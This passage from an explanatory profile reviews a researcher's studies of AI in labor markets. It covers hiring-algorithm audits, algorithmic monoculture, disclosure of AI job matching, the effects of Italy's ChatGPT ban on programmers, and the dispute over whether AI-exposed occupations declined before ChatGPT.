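The first recommendation has the strongest support, because the same records pass the test in one form and fail it in the other. The second and third depend more on how far the findings apply elsewhere. All the data come from one vendor, and software that reads résumés may behave differently from games. The team also did not see whom the employers hired or how recruiters used the software's recommendations. They admit that their critical findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they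 give this as one reason for the fourth recommendation.

### Would varied algorithms leave fewer people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture, in which firms use the same hiring algorithm, does not leave more people without jobs. Suppose two firms have one job each, and candidates A, B and C apply to both. If both firms use an algorithm that ranks them A, B, C, the first firm hires A, the second hires B, and C has no job. If the second firm instead uses its own algorithm, which ranks them C, B, A, it hires C, and B has no job. One person misses out in both cases because the algorithms affect only who is hired, not how many jobs there are.

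If every firm hired all candidates above a fixed score, more people would have jobs when firms used different algorithms than when they shared one. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this model simply assumes the extra jobs exist. They also see no clear reason why monoculture would keep the same people out of work year after year, since a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. Pymetrics stored game results for up to 330 days, during which the results could not reflect such changes.

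Much of the disagreement is about the value of passing the first screen. In a separate manuscript, Creel argues that an applicant has a chance at a job only if a human will consider the application. Hedden and Raghavan think human consideration is usually worth little to someone who does not get the job. They compare applicants to sports teams, which can have a chance at the title even if they later miss the playoffs.

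The exclusion argument is based on recommendations in real hiring and assumes that people who get none are worse off. Hedden and Raghavan's argument is based on models with a fixed number of jobs, in which algorithms make the whole hiring decision. They discuss the 2023 study of commercial systems but not the pymetrics data. The two arguments can both be right, because the pymetrics models could have recommended every applicant without creating any jobs, and the records do not show who found work elsewhere. Settling the question would require data on later employment, ideally from markets that moved toward or away from a shared algorithm. The findings on adverse impact do not depend on the answer, since a racial gap at one position would matter even if no other employer used pymetrics.

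Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more convincing, that many algorithms gather more information than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate, equally accurate algorithms made better hires than firms that shared one. A single algorithm that averaged the separate estimates did best, but building it might be impractical.

### When jobseekers know that AI chose them

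The pymetrics data covered only people who had already applied. Bana and Kevin Boudreau, an economist at Northeastern University, studied whether people pursue a job in the first place after learning that AI matched them to it. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports their field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about one quarter lower when the message disclosed AI matching than when it named a human source or no source. Bana lists the working paper as "Reject and Resubmit" at *MIS Quarterly*, meaning the journal rejected one version but invited another.

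The experiment described in the 2023 draft involved 4,534 students and a US university's online platform for short-term skilled jobs. Students received emails encouraging them to apply for one of eight jobs. They were randomly assigned to one of three versions, which attributed the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, attributed it to the employer or gave no source. Both attributions were true, because employers had chosen keywords and software had matched them to students' LinkedIn profiles. Random assignment meant that the quality of the match was the same on average in all three groups.

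Across all students, 8.2 percent clicked on the link to the job. Disclosing AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with giving no source, while naming the employer made almost no difference. The draft's introduction mistakenly gives the drop as 8.2 points. Bana and Boudreau divide 2.3 by 8.2 and report a 28 percent fall, but the 8.2 percent includes the students who learned about the AI. Compared with the group given no source, the fall is about 26 percent, close to the figure in the current abstract.

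The draft links the drop mainly to students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Their click rate fell by 4.79 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.5 points among STEM students. The team interpreted this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, among people less familiar with them. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence that they responded differently is weak.

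In the current abstract, Bana and Boudreau report that responses varied in line with what people would expect of AI matching, namely how good the match would be, what information it used and how many others would be competing. These relationships were strongest among jobseekers with STEM backgrounds. The abstract describes how closely responses followed expectations, while the draft compares the average drop in each group. STEM jobseekers could show a small average drop even if they respond strongly when they expect heavy competition and hardly at all when they expect a good match.

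The explanation has also changed between versions. In the draft, students in fields that employers considered a good match were put off as much as the rest, and the team rejected doubts about the quality of AI recommendations as an explanation for the drop. The abstract, however, lists expected match quality among the likely reasons. It also distinguishes reactions based on expected payoffs, which may last, from attitudes toward AI, which may fade.

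The reason matters for disclosure rules, such as Illinois's requirement that employers notify applicants if AI will analyze their video interviews. If jobseekers dislike AI, such notices may deter fewer of them as the technology becomes familiar. If they expect more competition, employers could address the concern by saying how many people they have invited. However, the experiment tested invitations to apply rather than notices about screening, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than completing an application.

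## Generative AI, programmers and the job market

Bana's hiring studies concern algorithms that sort job applicants, but generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, can also do part of the work those applicants are seeking. Bana has co-written two working papers on the effects on workers. In the first, programmers who lost access to ChatGPT for a few weeks produced less code. In the second, which covers the US labor market, conditions in the occupations most exposed to AI began to worsen months before ChatGPT came out.

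### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and its maker, OpenAI, blocked users there until April 28. People who choose to use a new tool often differ in skill or motivation from those who don't, which makes the tool's effect hard to measure. The ban avoided this problem because it affected everyone in Italy at once.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the ban as a natural experiment. The other authors, Sardar Bonabi, Vijay Gurbaxani and Tingting Nian, work at the University of California, Irvine. The team followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it.

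The team used difference-in-differences, as in the data breach study, but compared proportional changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly contributions per user fall from 6.0 to 5.7 in Italy, a ratio of 0.95, and rise from 5.0 to 5.1 in France and Portugal, a ratio of 1.02. The estimated effect is 0.95 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.93, which is a fall of about 7 percent. This estimate is right only if, without the ban, Italian activity would have changed by the same proportion as activity in the other two countries. The team found no significant departure from that pattern in the eight weeks before the ban. They also matched Italian users to similar users elsewhere.

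| Outcome | Change during the ban | Change after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Code output (new projects, code changes and proposed additions) | −6.4% | not significant |
| Use of new programming languages | −8.4% | not significant |
| Knowledge sharing (code reviews, issue reports and discussions) | not significant | +9.6% |

All the changes are relative to the weeks before the ban. The code output result is the best supported of the three. The fall in new languages is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

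The 9.6 percent rise in knowledge sharing is harder to interpret, because it compares two periods when Italians had access to ChatGPT, before and after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues present the rise as a benefit of access and suggest that programmers spent some of the time they saved helping others, but it could partly be a rebound from the interruption.

The effects varied with experience, which the team measured by the age of a user's GitHub account. Output fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the rest. The middle half took up 15.2 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban and shared 22.3 percent more knowledge afterward. Bonabi and colleagues recommend that companies use language models to help new programmers become productive and encourage mid-level programmers to use them for collaboration.

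Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban but found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italian users resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Users with newer accounts became more active without ChatGPT and had a larger share of their proposed code accepted.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that this is too short, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. But the length of the window cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 7.9 percent fall in output in the first week of the ban, which includes the same four days.

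The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions over a week. A programmer who kept working every day but made fewer changes would affect only the second measure. The teams also used different comparison countries and drew the line between new and experienced users in different places. These differences don't readily explain why new users did better without ChatGPT in one study and worse in the other.

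Both studies concern ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023, when it mostly answered one request at a time. AI models can now carry out long programming tasks as agents, so losing them could have a much larger effect, and on different people.

### What LLM exposure measures

ChatGPT reached most countries at once when it launched in November 2022, so the launch's effects are harder to study by comparing countries than those of the Italian ban. Researchers therefore compare occupations by *LLM exposure*, the share of their tasks that language models could affect.

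The most common measure of exposure comes from Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, including Daniel Rock, who worked with Bana on work2vec. A task in O\*NET scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. Among broad occupation groups, exposure runs from 0.07 in construction to 0.74 in computing and mathematics. These scores describe what the models could do, whether or not workers use them.

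### Three tests of the timing

If language models caused the recent trouble in occupations exposed to AI, most of it should have come after ChatGPT's launch. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of data. Bana had already built the Course-Skill Atlas with Morgan Frank, Alireza Javadian Sabet and Renzhe Yu, and Lisa Simon of the data company Revelio Labs joined them. All five designed the research and wrote the paper, and Frank and Javadian Sabet gathered the data and ran the analysis. The team released the paper in January 2026 and revised it that October.

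The first test uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and broad occupation group, the team estimated *unemployment risk*, roughly the share of the group's workers claiming benefits. This risk is typically 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations than in barely exposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office workers could keep their jobs by working from home. It began to narrow in early 2022, and in some quarters from 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations was rising months before ChatGPT launched and leveled off afterward.

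Rising interest rates are one possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched. Frank and colleagues found a large effect after the launch when they left the interest rate out of their analysis, but no significant effect in the same data when they allowed the gap between occupations to vary with the rate. In a study that dates the arrival of AI to November 2022, the effect of higher rates could therefore look like an effect of AI.

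The study cannot show that interest rates were responsible, because it cannot separate their effect from other changes that happened as rates rose. The team notes that technology companies were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and that a tax rule made software development more expensive from 2022. Remote work was also changing early-career hiring.

GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI tool that completes lines of code, became widely available in June 2022. It might have affected programmers, but probably not the office, legal and architecture workers whose risk rose at about the same time. Employers might also have cut jobs because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues reply that risk should then have kept rising as the tools spread, and nationally it did not. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk did rise after the launch for computing and mathematics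 workers, and the team cannot rule out that AI contributed there.

### New graduates

People who have never held a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the first test misses most new graduates. The second test uses 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs. For each graduating class, the team calculated a *job gap* in every month after May of the graduation year:

job gap = 100 × (class's share of new jobs at a given exposure level − class's share of all new jobs) ÷ class's share of all new jobs

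As a hypothetical example, suppose the class of 2022 fills 10 percent of all new jobs in a month but 8 percent of the most exposed ones. Its job gap is 100 × (8 − 10) ÷ 10, or −20, which means it fills 20 percent fewer of the most exposed jobs than it would at its overall share of 10 percent.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same path. They took more than their share of exposed jobs in the first four months, and this lead faded after about half a year. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT. The shortfall did not appear in the least exposed jobs. However, recent classes also fell behind in well-paid jobs, whether exposed or not, which suggests a wider problem for graduates.

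One apparent effect of AI disappeared when the team counted only jobs that began within a set time of graduation. Before 2023, graduates who entered exposed jobs had found work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they appeared to take longer. The records of new jobs end in December 2024, so the team could follow earlier classes for three years but these two for much less. When it counted only jobs that began within 12 months of May of the graduation year, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster, by about the same margin as before the pandemic. For the 2024 graduates, with a six-month limit, there was no significant difference.

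### Did exposed coursework help?

For the third test, Frank and colleagues used syllabi from each graduate's university and field to measure how closely the graduate's likely courses matched tasks that language models could affect. If AI had made these skills redundant, graduates who had studied them should have done worse after ChatGPT's release.

In a sample of 1.26 million graduates, those with more exposed coursework had slightly shorter job searches after the launch. Each standard deviation of coursework exposure was associated with a search only about 0.02 standard deviations shorter. The association held when the team compared whole graduating classes, which matters because graduates who search longer are more likely to start work after any given date.

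The evidence on pay is weaker than the abstract suggests. The team reports higher first-job pay for these graduates when they entered highly exposed occupations. But the coefficients in their main model imply that, in jobs one standard deviation above average exposure, more exposed coursework went with slightly lower pay both before and after ChatGPT, though the shortfall shrank from about 0.020 to 0.005 standard deviations.

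The extra pay for taking a more exposed job fell by about 70 percent after the launch. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this is what one would expect if AI were to blame.

None of these associations is causal, because students choose their universities, majors and jobs. The newest syllabi date from 2017, so the test doesn't cover courses that teach students to use AI. The team advises universities to keep teaching writing, coding and information synthesis, with more emphasis on checking what a model produces. This may be good advice, but other researchers' experiments, in which AI made workers more productive, support it more than the graduates' results do.

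### The dispute over young workers

The best-known opposing evidence comes from Bana's longtime co-author Erik Brynjolfsson. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They thank Bana, among others, for feedback.

They find no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but among workers aged 22 to 25 they find a growing gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to it. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

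Two further findings make AI a plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. The declines are also smaller among older workers. Higher interest rates or a general hiring slump would not obviously produce this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

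Each team has responded to the other's evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. In their data, these occupations boomed during the pandemic and had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. They argue that a simple correction should have ended there, but the gap grew by roughly another 18 percentage points and kept growing after interest rates peaked.

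Frank and colleagues reply that the gap widened gradually, with no sudden drop at ChatGPT's launch, and that it shrinks when the payroll team controls for education. That control cuts the estimate from 18 to 9 percentage points in the main comparison of the most and least exposed occupations. One would expect this if the market for college graduates had weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

The first point is not strong evidence against AI as the cause, because a technology that improves and spreads gradually should have gradual effects. Frank and colleagues stress that language models improved continuously and that no single date separates the periods before and after AI. The second point is more serious but also ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education would remove part of AI's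 effect along with the effects of unrelated causes.

The teams also disagree about the effect of interest rates, partly because they tested it differently. Frank and colleagues tracked the national rate over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation had been to rate changes before 2020, and their estimate barely changed. They concede that this measure mainly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

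Some of the conflict arises because the datasets cover different people. The payroll gap comes from reduced hiring, and people who aren't hired rarely appear in unemployment claims. Claims could therefore level off while young people found it harder to get hired. The LinkedIn data do cover first jobs, but only to the end of 2024. The claims data end in October 2025, eight months before the payroll data, and Frank and colleagues say that their findings are not a forecast.

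The 19 percent figure from the payroll data should not be applied to the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points at ADP's client firms but only 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference elsewhere.

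Frank and colleagues have good evidence that the decline began before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it. It is also reasonable to think that AI has added to the decline since, particularly for young workers in jobs that AI can automate. To find out how much, researchers would need data that link workers to employers and show which employers adopted AI.

### Putting a price on tasks

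All these studies compare whole occupations, although AI usually affects some tasks within a job more than others. In January 2026, ADP Research and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a "job unbundling" project to measure the value of individual tasks. LSE lists Bana as a participant. The first results, published in July 2026, are by Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, and Andrew Wang, a research scientist at the Stanford lab.

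In *Unbundling jobs*, Richardson and Wang linked the text of job postings to payroll records for about 7,000 workers in selected information technology jobs between 2019 and 2025. They identified 25 work activities in the postings and estimated how pay varied with each, controlling for age, gender, year and employer. Designing databases and advising others on technology were associated with higher pay, while monitoring systems and maintaining equipment were associated with lower pay. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work* that the project is also meant to show which tasks very different occupations have in common.

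Richardson and Wang then compared 2019–2022, which they label "pre-AI", with 2023–2025, which they label "post-AI". Diagnosing system problems, documenting technical designs and explaining technical details were among the activities that lost value. Frank and colleagues warn against this kind of dividing line, since interest rates and technology hiring also changed around that time. Richardson and Wang call their work an early proof of concept.

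### Public statements and peer review

LSE names the *New York Times*, *Marketplace* and *The Atlantic* among the outlets that have featured Bana's work. Bana lists the *Times* article, from July 7, 2025, as coverage of "Beyond Code". That paper's conclusions about ChatGPT's launch are the joint work of five authors, not a personal statement by Bana. Her 2022 comments to Stanford HAI were her own, but they were about the value of skills, not how many jobs AI would create or destroy.

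Bana has also worked on AI in her own profession. In 2025 and 2026, she organized workshops on the challenges AI poses for education. With Hemant Bhargava and six others, she wrote "Fighting Fire with Fire: Infusing AI into Peer Review to Sustain Quality Scholarship", which is forthcoming in *Management Science*. As the title indicates, she and her coauthors support using AI in peer review, in which researchers assess each other's work before publication.
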